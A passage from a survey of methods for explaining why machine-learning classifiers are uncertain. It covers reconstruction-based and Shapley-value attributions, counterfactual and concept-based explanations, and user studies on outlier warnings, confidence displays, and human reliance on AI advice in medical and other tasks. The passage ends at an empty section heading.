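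The classifier's own first part, the encoder, compresses each case for the decoder to rebuild. For a new case x with rebuilt version x̂, the system starts with the error for each feature:

ε_j = |x_j − x̂_j|

It then measures each feature's importance with a method called expected gradients:

φ_j = average over training cases x_i of (x_j − x_ij) × ∂f(x_i)/∂x_j

The derivative is the rate at which the prediction f changes with feature j, and the bracket is the difference between the new case and the training case on that feature. The system turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1,

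ω_j = |φ_j|/(|φ_1| + … + |φ_n|),

and reports ε_j × ω_j as the contribution of feature j. The total uncertainty is the sum of the contributions. Suppose three features have errors of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.02. The first feature has the largest error, but the second accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

In one example, a lung cancer model wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked but had a good diet. The "Smoker" entry contributed 0.48 of the total uncertainty of 0.92, his sex 0.24 and alcohol 0.11. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that one must know how much he smokes. The oncologist supplied both the reason for the doubt and the remedy, since the calculation shows only that the decoder rebuilt this entry badly and that the entry mattered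 to the prediction.

Wang and colleagues compared egRUE with established methods on four medical data sets. On the lung cancer data, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the prediction error was 0.69 for egRUE and 0.68 for the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities. On the colorectal cancer data, entropy had the higher correlation, at 0.70 compared with 0.60 for egRUE. On retinal scans and blood cell images, egRUE had the highest correlation of all the methods, at 0.44 and 0.55 respectively. The weighting seems to help a little, since the correlation on the lung cancer data was 0.59 without it, though the margins of error overlap.

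The method outperformed the others most clearly at recognising images unlike the training data. With a model trained on retinal scans, it detected scans of conditions the model had not learned with an AUROC of 97.7%, against 73.4% for the next best method. Its AUROC was almost as high, 96.1%, for scans of familiar conditions from another collection, where the model could still have given the right answer.

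The paper also proves that the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the uncertainty, but the proof assumes that every layer of the network is linear and invertible. If the encoder were invertible, a good decoder could rebuild any input perfectly, even one unlike the training data, and reconstruction error would carry no information. The theorem therefore adds little to the experiments.

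Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, can divide a prediction's uncertainty among the input features for any type of model. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, apply them to the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits when the model is certain to 1 bit when it gives both classes 50%. Let v(S) be the average entropy when the features in a set S are fixed at a patient's values and the others are drawn from the data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added to S, over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time to an empty set. The values add up to the difference between this patient's uncertainty and the average uncertainty across patients.

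Shapley values can correctly name the features behind the doubt without showing that their combination is the problem. For example, almost nobody in the training data may be both as tall and as light as a particular patient. If the average uncertainty is 0.3 bits, fixing only his height might raise it to 0.4, fixing only his weight might also raise it to 0.4, and fixing both might raise it to 0.9. Whichever feature is fixed first adds 0.1 bits and the other adds 0.5, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.3. Two features that each added 0.3 bits on their own would get the same values.

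Explanations of a prediction can completely miss the source of doubt. Watson and colleagues describe an outcome whose average depends only on a feature X and whose spread depends only on a feature Z. The standard method attributes the prediction entirely to X, although Z alone determines how far to trust it. In a test on film reviews, their method traced much of a model's doubt about one review to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

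With 40 features, the full calculation covers more than 500 billion sets for each one, so in practice the system uses a sample of them. It also has to fill in plausible values for the features that are not fixed. If it ignores how features vary together, it may measure the model's uncertainty about impossible patients, such as a toddler with an adult's weight.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system forecasts several quantities, explaining the uncertainty of each one separately can give a value of zero to a feature that only affects how they vary together. For example, a coming holiday might leave the uncertainty about Saturday's and Sunday's hospital admissions unchanged but make it more likely that both are high. The hospital would be more likely to run out of beds, yet the holiday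 would have a value of zero in both days' explanations. Koenen and colleagues therefore also explain the uncertainty of the whole forecast. They prove that a feature's value for the weekend equals its value for Saturday plus its value for Sunday given Saturday's admissions.

A short rule is easier to read than a list of numbers. In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) trained a model to predict bankruptcy from the records of 250 companies. They ran a randomised version of it 100 times on each company and labelled the prediction uncertain if between 20% and 80% of the runs predicted bankruptcy. A second model learned to predict this label with the rule that uncertainty is high when a company's competitiveness is "Average".

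Abeyrathna and Hafver attribute the doubt to mixed outcomes in the training data. But only 4 of the 56 companies with average competitiveness went bankrupt, which is far from an even split. The original model predicted that such companies would survive, while the randomised version usually predicted bankruptcy. The rule describes when the system is uncertain, but the uncertainty seems to come at least as much from how the randomised version learned as from the companies.

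### The smallest change that would make the system certain

Listing how much each feature contributes to the doubt shows which features matter but not what is wrong with them. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for a similar case about which the model would be certain, and uses the difference between the two cases to explain the doubt.

The obvious way to find such a case is to change the input in whatever direction lowers the uncertainty fastest. With a handwritten digit, this produces an image with scattered specks that makes the network certain but looks like noise to a person. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) avoids this by using a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic case g(z). It searches for the z that minimises

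L(z) = H(g(z)) + λ × (|g(z)_1 − x_1| + … + |g(z)_n − x_n|),

where H is the classifier's uncertainty and x is the original case. The first term favours certainty and the second favours small changes to few features. The search starts from the z that best represents x. At each step, the algorithm produces the case, computes the classifier's uncertainty and adjusts z to lower the total, for at most 35 steps.

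For a digit with a badly formed lower half, the system produces a plausible digit with that half corrected and highlights the pixels that changed. For tables of data, it highlights every category that changed and every number that moved by at least 15 percentile points. Some of these changes are impossible in real life. In one pair of cases in the paper, from data on reoffending, the uncertain case and the certain one differ in race as well as criminal record. The difference in race could alert a developer to a group with too few training cases, but the person concerned cannot act on it.

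CLUE's result depends on its generative model. If that model is too simple, it can't reproduce the odd details of an unusual case, and the uncertainty drops as soon as it redraws the input. CLUE then highlights whatever the generative model failed to reproduce, whether or not the classifier was uncertain about it. Wang and colleagues list not needing a generative model as an advantage of egRUE, but egRUE relies on a decoder, and a poor decoder could distort its explanations in much the same way.

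More than one small change may remove the doubt. A digit between a 4 and a 9 becomes clear if the writer closes the top or opens it wider. *δ-CLUE* (2021) searches for a varied set of altered versions of the case, all within a fixed distance of the original. Running this search for every case is slow, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds versions of the method that explain more than one case at a time and need less computation.

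### Concepts that a person can recognise

Highlighted pixels show where in an image the doubt arises but not what the model detected there. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) explains the doubt using concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many images. In one example, a network trained on dog breeds classifies a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white dog. The concepts that explain the prediction are a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those that explain the uncertainty are a wolf's head, fur and legs.

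To find the concepts, the system first computes the uncertainty of every image in a collection. It fits two bell curves to these scores to divide the images into a certain and an uncertain group. It then cuts the images into patches and represents each patch as a row of non-negative features in a table A. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as

A ≈ WVᵀ.

Each column of V is a concept, a pattern of features that tend to occur together, and W contains the amount of each concept in each patch. The system finds these concepts separately for the two groups. Finally, it varies the amount of each concept in an image and measures how much this changes the probability that the image belongs to the uncertain group. The concepts have no names, so a person has to look at typical patches and decide what they show, such as wolf fur or motion blur.

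A developer would label photographs of an unfamiliar animal and add them to the training data but discard blurred ones, so the distinction between the two matters. To test whether a system can make it, Roberts and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of dogs, spoiled a tenth of them with blur or noise, and added 150 photographs of things that the classifier had not learned. They then ranked the images to filter out the spoiled ones. Ranking by the amount of the noise concepts scored 88.4 out of 100 on average, against 79.9 for ranking by total uncertainty. A small classifier identified the noise concepts, which a person would do in practice.

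The method can also reveal patterns across a data set. Roberts and colleagues applied it to a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Among the uncertain predictions of "physician", the most important concept included female pronouns, a possible sign of gender bias that would be hard to spot in a single biography. Concepts explain doubt less well when its source is not visible or is smaller than a patch.

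### The nearest training cases

The most direct way to explain the doubt is to show the training cases closest to the new one, for example the nearest one from each class in feature space. If the new case is ambiguous, the person will see similar examples with different outcomes, whereas if it is novel, even the closest example will look different and the person may see why. Examples can also reveal an error that the distance alone would not, such as when a dog's close neighbours are all cats.

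This works only if cases that are close in feature space also look alike to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* with photographs of butterflies and moths and with chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. Their networks were right about 97% of the time on both tasks. The researchers asked laypeople to classify an image after showing them one labelled example from each class, but not the network's answer.

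| How the researchers chose the examples | Butterflies and moths: people's accuracy | Chest X-rays: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by the network's features | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest after training on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The network's nearest examples were much worse than random ones for butterflies and moths, but the difference for X-rays was too small to be reliable. A classifier may separate its classes by details that people don't notice, so it may place two photographs close together even when a person would see little resemblance.

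To bring the two kinds of similarity closer, Liu and colleagues asked people which of two images looked more like a third. They trained the network on 4,000 such answers for butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for X-rays, together with the class labels. If people found image a closer to image r than image b, the additional loss is

max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance in feature space. The loss is zero once a is closer to r than b by at least 1.

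People's accuracy improved greatly, but the cause is less clear. When people compared the two networks' nearest examples from the image's own class, they found the retrained network's example more similar to the image only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for X-rays. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from better examples of the other class. Radiologists may judge the similarity of X-rays differently from laypeople, so a hospital would need to collect judgments from its own doctors.

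A developer could find convincing examples more easily with a second network trained only to judge similarity as people do. Liu and colleagues advise against this and call it persuasion, because the examples would support an answer that the classifier had reached in another way.

### Matching the response to the source

The best explanation depends partly on whether a case is ambiguous or novel. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose that when epistemic uncertainty is high, the system should report that it lacks training data for the case instead of explaining its prediction. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it should show the nearest training case with a different outcome. If both are low, it should list the features most important to the prediction.

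Zhu and colleagues tested the idea that a list of important features is unstable near the border between classes. They changed each case slightly in ten data sets and measured how much the importance scores changed. The scores were usually less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher, but with one way of estimating that uncertainty, the rank correlation between uncertainty and instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. On the data set with the lowest correlation, it rose to 0.52 when they left out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Cases with high aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have a close neighbour with a different outcome, which is almost true by definition.

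The procedure only works if the system can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A common method uses an ensemble. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. If three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is 1 bit, the aleatoric part is 0.65 and the epistemic part is 0.35. The networks disagree widely, yet almost two-thirds of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If all three give 0.98 for a case far from the training data, the epistemic part is zero, and the procedure would list the important features without warning of any problem.

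The dog-breed test showed the same difficulty. Rankings by total and by aleatoric uncertainty scored within one point of each other for every type of blur and noise, so separating them added almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues got more consistent results from estimates based on neighbouring training cases than from ensembles. A system that has to choose between explanations should probably also use distances and neighbours to make that choice.

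For the person who has to act, the most useful thing about a source of doubt is what can be done about it.

| Source of doubt | Typical sign | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unreadable input | A clear value for that input would remove the doubt | Check the sensor or repeat the measurement |
| Overlap between classes | Many close training cases with different outcomes | Order a test that separates them |
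| Gap in the training data | No close training cases | Ask an expert, and collect similar cases for the future |

A gap needs two responses because collecting data helps future patients but not the present one. A test is worth ordering only if its result could change the decision. The commander has reason to check the camera because a report of violence would affect his choice of route and escort. If he would take Route A with a heavy escort whatever the camera showed, he could skip the check.

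Explanations can also help people choose which test to run. Watson and colleagues simulated data in which five of ten features determined the uncertainty, deleted half of all the values, and ranked the features by Shapley value. A feature that affected the uncertainty ranked above one that did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the ranking gives modest help in deciding which missing value to obtain first. Sometimes no available test would resolve the doubt, and people have to prepare for more than one outcome.

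### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually makes the system uncertain. Whether it helps people is a separate question, which small user studies of egRUE and CLUE also examined. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out for explanations of predictions. One check is whether the contributions an explanation assigns add up to the quantity it explains. egRUE's contributions add up by definition, so passing this check is no evidence that it divides the total correctly.

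A more demanding test is feature flipping, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applies to explanations of uncertainty. The tester removes the features' values one at a time, starting with the feature that contributes most according to the explanation, and records how the uncertainty changes. If the explanation is faithful, the first few removals should cause most of the change. However, the replacement values may form a combination unlike anything in the training data, which can itself raise the uncertainty.

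Retraining avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues deleted from the data the features with the largest contributions and trained a new model. They show this test only for the colorectal cancer data, where the new model separated patients better when egRUE had selected the features than when unweighted reconstruction error had. In a related test on blood cell images, they compared egRUE with three variants that compute importance differently. The scores were 0.148 for egRUE and 0.144 for the closest variant, a difference too small to mean much without margins of error.

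It is also unclear whether retraining shows which features caused the doubt. A model stays accurate when it loses useless features, so good accuracy after the deletion does not show that the deleted features were the cause. In the lung cancer example, deleting "Smoker" would presumably make the predictions worse, although the oncologist agreed that the entry was a problem. The retrained model also differs from the one the doctor uses.

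Researchers can avoid much of this by adding a known source of doubt to the data. Watson and colleagues added a little random noise to one feature in each of four data sets. That feature then stood out with large positive or negative Shapley values, even though the altered values rarely fell outside the range of the training data.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on entirely artificial data. They trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the truth, and drew cases from it to train a classifier and a separate generative model for CLUE. They could then check whether the changes CLUE proposed reduced the true uncertainty or just exploited a quirk of the classifier. They compared three methods, and CLUE was the best in four of ten comparisons, including both on handwritten digits. A method that replaces selected features with their expected values was also best in four, all on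 tables with between 4 and 23 features. The third method, which follows the steepest fall in uncertainty, was best in one, and the remaining comparison was a tie. For an ordinary table of patient data, CLUE's more elaborate search may therefore not be worth the effort.

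## Do people decide better when told that a case is unusual or that the system is unsure?

An accurate report of a system's doubt is useful only if people act on it sensibly. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong, provides the most direct evidence on unusual cases, from three experiments. Participants received predictions from an AI and could adjust them. Some predictions were for inliers, cases that resembled the training data, and others were for outliers, where the AI had to extrapolate.

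The researchers expected people to adjust predictions for ordinary cases and outliers by similar amounts, although outliers need larger adjustments. For example, suppose software underestimates delivery times by 10 minutes on ordinary routes and by 50 minutes on routes unlike any in its training data. A dispatcher who sees only ordinary routes can learn to add 10 minutes, and one who sees only unusual routes can learn to add 50. A dispatcher who sees both and always adds 30 will be 20 minutes off on every route.

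In the first experiment, which took place online, participants who faced both inliers and outliers deviated 143% to 176% more from the best possible prediction than participants who faced only one kind. The second experiment tested warnings, which told participants when a case's feature values were outliers, and "endorsements", which told them when the values were inliers. Warnings reduced the average deviation by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

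A 49% reduction does not fully undo a 143% increase. The table sets the deviation of people who faced only one kind of case at 100 and applies the reductions to the range for people who faced both kinds.

| Participants | Deviation from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Only inliers or only outliers | 100 |
| Both kinds, no message | 243 to 276 |
| Both kinds, endorsements | 175 to 199 |
| Both kinds, warnings | 158 to 179 |
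| Both kinds, warnings and endorsements | 124 to 141 |

This calculation assumes that participants in the second experiment would have been as far off without help as those in the first. If so, the two messages together removed about four-fifths of the extra deviation, but people still did somewhat worse than those who never had to distinguish the two kinds of case.

Endorsements, which a developer might overlook, helped almost as much as warnings. People who adjust every prediction by a moderate amount also make the good ones worse, and an endorsement marks the ones to leave alone. In daily use, though, most cases would carry an endorsement, and people might stop reading it.

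The third experiment added "fringeliers", cases with features only slightly outside the range of the training data. A warning that is either on or off cannot distinguish these from extreme cases. If the oldest patient in the training data was 65, a patient of 66 triggers the same warning as one of 95, although the model is probably still reliable for the 66-year-old. People who respond by adjusting the prediction a lot could make a good prediction worse. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warnings and endorsements still worked when these cases were included.

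The warnings depend on feature values, so a simple version would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A warning also doesn't show in which direction the AI is wrong or by how much, so people need some knowledge of their own to make a better adjustment.

### What people do without a warning

Warnings about unusual cases would be unnecessary if people could recognise those cases themselves. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people handle such cases in three tasks. Participants used real criminal records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another. In the third, they chose a person's profession from five options after reading a short online biography.

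The researchers trained a simple model for each task on data that excluded defendants under 25 (release task), defendants under 26 (reoffending task), or biographies shorter than 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases like the training data and ten of the excluded kind. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. Three groups saw the AI's prediction for every case, two studied examples of its predictions beforehand but worked alone, and one had no help.

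Liu, Lai and Tan chose the limits on age and length to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible outside the training data. It dropped by about 10 percentage points in the two crime tasks and 7 in the profession task. The table compares the AI with people working without help, on the cases those people saw. Those cases are a sample, so the AI's drops on them differ slightly from the figures above.

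| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Like the training data | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Release before trial | Younger defendants | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Like the training data | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Younger defendants | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Like the training data | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Shorter biographies | 68.4% | 76.6% |

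On cases like the training data, every group did worse than the AI in every task. On younger defendants, four of the six groups did slightly better than the AI in the release task, and one did slightly better in the reoffending task, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. One of the four groups worked without the AI's help, so its result can't be due to that help. On shorter biographies, every group still did worse than the AI.

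The gap between people and AI was smaller outside the training data, but this is weak evidence that people add something there. Guessing would score 50% in the crime tasks, so an AI that is right 55% of the time is easy to match. Seeing its predictions did not reliably change people's accuracy in either crime task. In the profession task, where the AI was much better than people, its predictions did help.

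In the crime tasks, participants agreed with the AI about 10 points less often on younger defendants, and in the release task they agreed less often with its wrong predictions in particular. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that people seem to recognise that the AI is more likely to be wrong about these defendants. A simpler explanation is that people and the AI judged younger defendants by different criteria. In the release task, agreement also fell in the groups that could not see the AI's predictions and so can't have been reacting to them. In the reoffending task, the fall was not reliable in two of the three groups that could see the predictions.

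Participants also had little chance of knowing which cases were unusual. The basic display showed the defendant's age, the AI's answer and coloured highlights on the features behind that answer, but nothing marked the defendants who were younger than anyone in the training data. A participant had no reason to treat a 24-year-old differently from a 25-year-old. Because the experiment tested how people behave without a warning, it can't show what a warning would have changed. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also studies how people rely on models under "covariate shift", the statistical term for a change in the mix of inputs.

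### A confidence display for pharmacists

Many systems show a confidence score but give no warning about unusual cases. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested such a display in a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. They compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI's advice.

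Half of the pharmacists saw plain advice, which listed whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities that the AI gave to different drugs. Lester and colleagues produced the histogram by running a neural network 50 times on each image with dropout switched on. The network identifies the right drug in 98.46% of images, which would have left too few mistakes to study, so they selected images for which the advice was right for only 82 of the 100 bottles.

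The table gives the share of correct decisions. The pharmacists working alone had no advice, so their column has one figure for all bottles with the right drug and one for all bottles with the wrong drug.

| Situation | Bottles per person | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, advice to accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, advice to reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
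| Wrong drug, advice to reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, advice to accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram did better than those who saw plain advice in three of the four situations. They did worse overall because they did worse in by far the most common situation, when the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle. They rejected 5.9% of these bottles, compared with 0.8% in the plain-advice group.

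Lester and colleagues emphasise that the histogram protected against the most dangerous mistake, advice to accept the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, which makes 30 decisions per group. The rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions, a difference of two. The result for correct advice to reject is better evidence because it comes from 330 decisions per group.

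Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious and led them to reject more bottles whatever the AI advised. This fits three of the situations. But when the AI wrongly advised rejecting the right drug, pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer bottles than those without it. They may have seen from a spread-out histogram that this advice was weak. If so, the histogram improved their judgment as well as making them more cautious.

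Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. In the trial, 24% of the bottles contained the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions, 15 of them wrongly, the AI's advice is right 98.46% of the time for both correct and incorrect bottles, and pharmacists respond to advice as they did in the trial. With plain advice, they would miss about 1.3 of the 15 errors and needlessly reject 11 correct bottles. With the histogram, they would miss about 0.6 errors and needlessly reject 59 correct bottles. They would therefore do about 75 extra double-checks for each extra error they catch. A double-check takes little time and a wrong drug can kill, so this may well be worthwhile, but pharmacists probably wouldn't behave exactly as they did in the trial if errors were so rare.

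The histogram group also decided faster than the plain-advice group in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds. When the AI correctly advised rejecting the wrong drug, for example, the histogram group took 5.4 seconds and the plain-advice group took 6.3. This is surprising because the histogram group had more to look at. Its members were about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference.

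The uncertainty display significantly increased the pharmacists' trust in the AI, according to a separate analysis that Lester and colleagues summarise. Yet the pharmacists who saw the display were more likely to reject bottles the AI had correctly advised them to accept. A survey of trust would have given a misleading idea of how they used the advice.

### Agreement without better judgment

Information about uncertainty should make people rely less on a prediction when the uncertainty is high. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants estimated each rent alone, saw the model's prediction, and then estimated again. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four groups also saw a curve showing how likely each rent was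 according to the model. Depending on the group, the curve had a narrow peak, a wide peak, a lopsided peak, or two separate peaks.

People who saw the narrow peak moved closest to the model's prediction, but those who saw any other curve still ended up at least as close to it as those who saw no curve. When the curve had two peaks, the prediction lay between them, at a rent the curve showed to be unlikely, and people moved towards it anyway. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty effectively persuades people to agree with a model. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the five groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

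The experiment also can't show whether people's estimates became more accurate. McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand, so the width of a curve did not reflect how far off the model was likely to be. They also treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they paid bonuses for accuracy, so an estimate counted as more accurate the closer it was to the prediction. People who trusted the model more tended to change their estimates more, but did not reliably end up closer to its prediction.

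Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They asked 50 laypeople to judge from photographs whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the network's raw score as a percentage, and one saw a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to improve its calibration.

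A fourth group saw the adjusted score as a frequency. If the score was 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. This was the only group that was more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was higher. In the two groups shown percentages, the score had no detectable effect on whether people switched.

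This display uses frequencies instead of percentages, but it also exaggerates differences in confidence. Its last number is the confidence squared, so a score of 90% becomes 81 cases and a score of 60% becomes 36. People may have reacted to the larger gap, so the result doesn't show that they understand frequencies better than percentages. The wording is also strange, since an AI that gave 100 cases the same score of 72% would presumably call all of them benign.

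None of the displays stopped people from following wrong advice. Participants who had first answered correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the adjusted percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. There are too few cases to rank the displays, but there is no sign that any of them helped.

A better display may not be enough, because making people more responsive to a confidence score helps only if the score is low when the AI is wrong. In one melanoma case, 86% of participants correctly identified the cancer before they saw the AI's answer, but the AI called it benign with a raw confidence of 94%. A person who pays close attention to confidence would have more reason to give up the right answer here than in a case with a score of 64%.

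Cao and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, frequencies helped people adjust their trust to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another, stating the AI's overall accuracy increased reliance even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is chance level in a task with two possible answers.

### When a confidence score can improve a decision

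A little arithmetic explains many of these results. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let a be the chance that the AI is right about such a case and b the chance that the person is. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the AI is the one who is right is

a(1 − b)/(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. It is above 50% whenever a is greater than b. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. A confidence score can then change her decision only if it sometimes drops below her own chance of being right.

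In the skin cancer experiment, the AI's confidence could hardly fall below the average participant's own accuracy. Participants were right 53% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, and the confidence of a system with two possible answers is never below 50%. They would have scored 80% by copying the AI every time, but they scored only 67%. A layperson with no special knowledge of a case needs to be persuaded to follow good advice more than she needs to know the AI's exact confidence.

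This explains how a deliberately inaccurate score can help. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, and a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

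The next table compares accuracy in these tasks, before the researchers altered the confidence, with the skin cancer and pharmacy experiments.

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | about 80% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | about 80% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | about 80% | 76.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | about 80% | 73.6% |
| Skin cancer (laypeople) | 53% | 80% | 67% |
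| Pills (pharmacists, with histogram) | 91.3% | 82% | 93.1% |

Advice helped in every task, but in the first five, people would have done better still by always following it. They changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. The researchers therefore trained a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If A is the size of the advice's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong), the display shows

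1/(1 + e^(−(αA + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 96%. The adjustment changes only the stated confidence, not the recommended answer.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, those who saw the exaggerated confidence improved more in nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated the paintings and cities tasks in Britain, final accuracy with exaggerated confidence was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain across both countries was statistically significant. It was larger in the tasks where the advice was more accurate, as expected if exaggeration works by making people follow advice more often.

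Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. Their model of behaviour gives a further reason to avoid it in decision aids for unusual cases. It predicts that people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confidently wrong, and ordinary classifiers tend to give such advice far from their training data. Exaggerating confidence improves average results if most advice is good, but worsens them in the cases where a person most needs to disagree.

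The pharmacists, by contrast, were more accurate than the AI's advice. With the advice, they did better than either they or the AI did alone, which is called complementary performance. But the researchers had deliberately made the AI's mistakes common. The actual network might do better alone than any of the groups in the trial.

People also misjudge the two chances in the formula. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, similarly link the usefulness of an AI's confidence to how well it aligns with the person's own. Even a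 perfectly calibrated score of 75% is a poor guide for someone who is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time.

People make a related mistake when the AI agrees with them. If either the person or the AI is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are independent, a shared answer is right about 90% of the time. If both relied on the same clue, the second opinion adds much less. In an interview about this research with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher said people fail to account for this overlap, and suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using. In the skin cancer experiment, participants' confidence rose by about 14 points on average when the AI agreed with them.

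Showing uncertainty has helped more clearly when people choose an action with known costs than when they must decide whose answer is right. McGrath and colleagues cite a game in which players used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Players who also saw error bars made more profit, although adding explicit probabilities did not increase profit further. Players of a farming game also earned more when they saw the uncertainty of weather forecasts. In such games, a 30% chance of snow can justify salting even though snow is unlikely, so the probability is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the weather. Many medical decisions are similar, since a doctor may order a test for a disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

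The outlier experiments share two features with the successful games. People could make a larger or smaller adjustment in response to the message, and the message concerned cases where the AI's prediction needed more correction. A confidence score has the second feature only if it falls when the AI can't predict a case well. None of the confidence experiments here was designed to test this with cases unlike the training data, so they can't show that a score could replace an outlier warning.

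A misleading score may even discourage people from thinking for themselves. Participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident. That saves time on familiar cases, but a falsely high score on a novel case reduces scrutiny when it is needed most. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide alone when it is confident and give people the uncertain cases, together with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing compared with letting them decide those cases unaided.

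## Does explaining the doubt help more than reporting it?

A confidence score or an outlier warning shows people that a prediction is doubtful, but not why. An explanation of the doubt, such as a set of similar past cases or a list of the features that add the most uncertainty, might help them decide what to do about it. To test this, researchers would need to show two groups the same predictions with the same uncertainty scores, give only one group the explanation, and compare the groups' decisions. Most existing studies change something else at the same time or measure something other than decisions.

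### Similar patients in stroke rehabilitation

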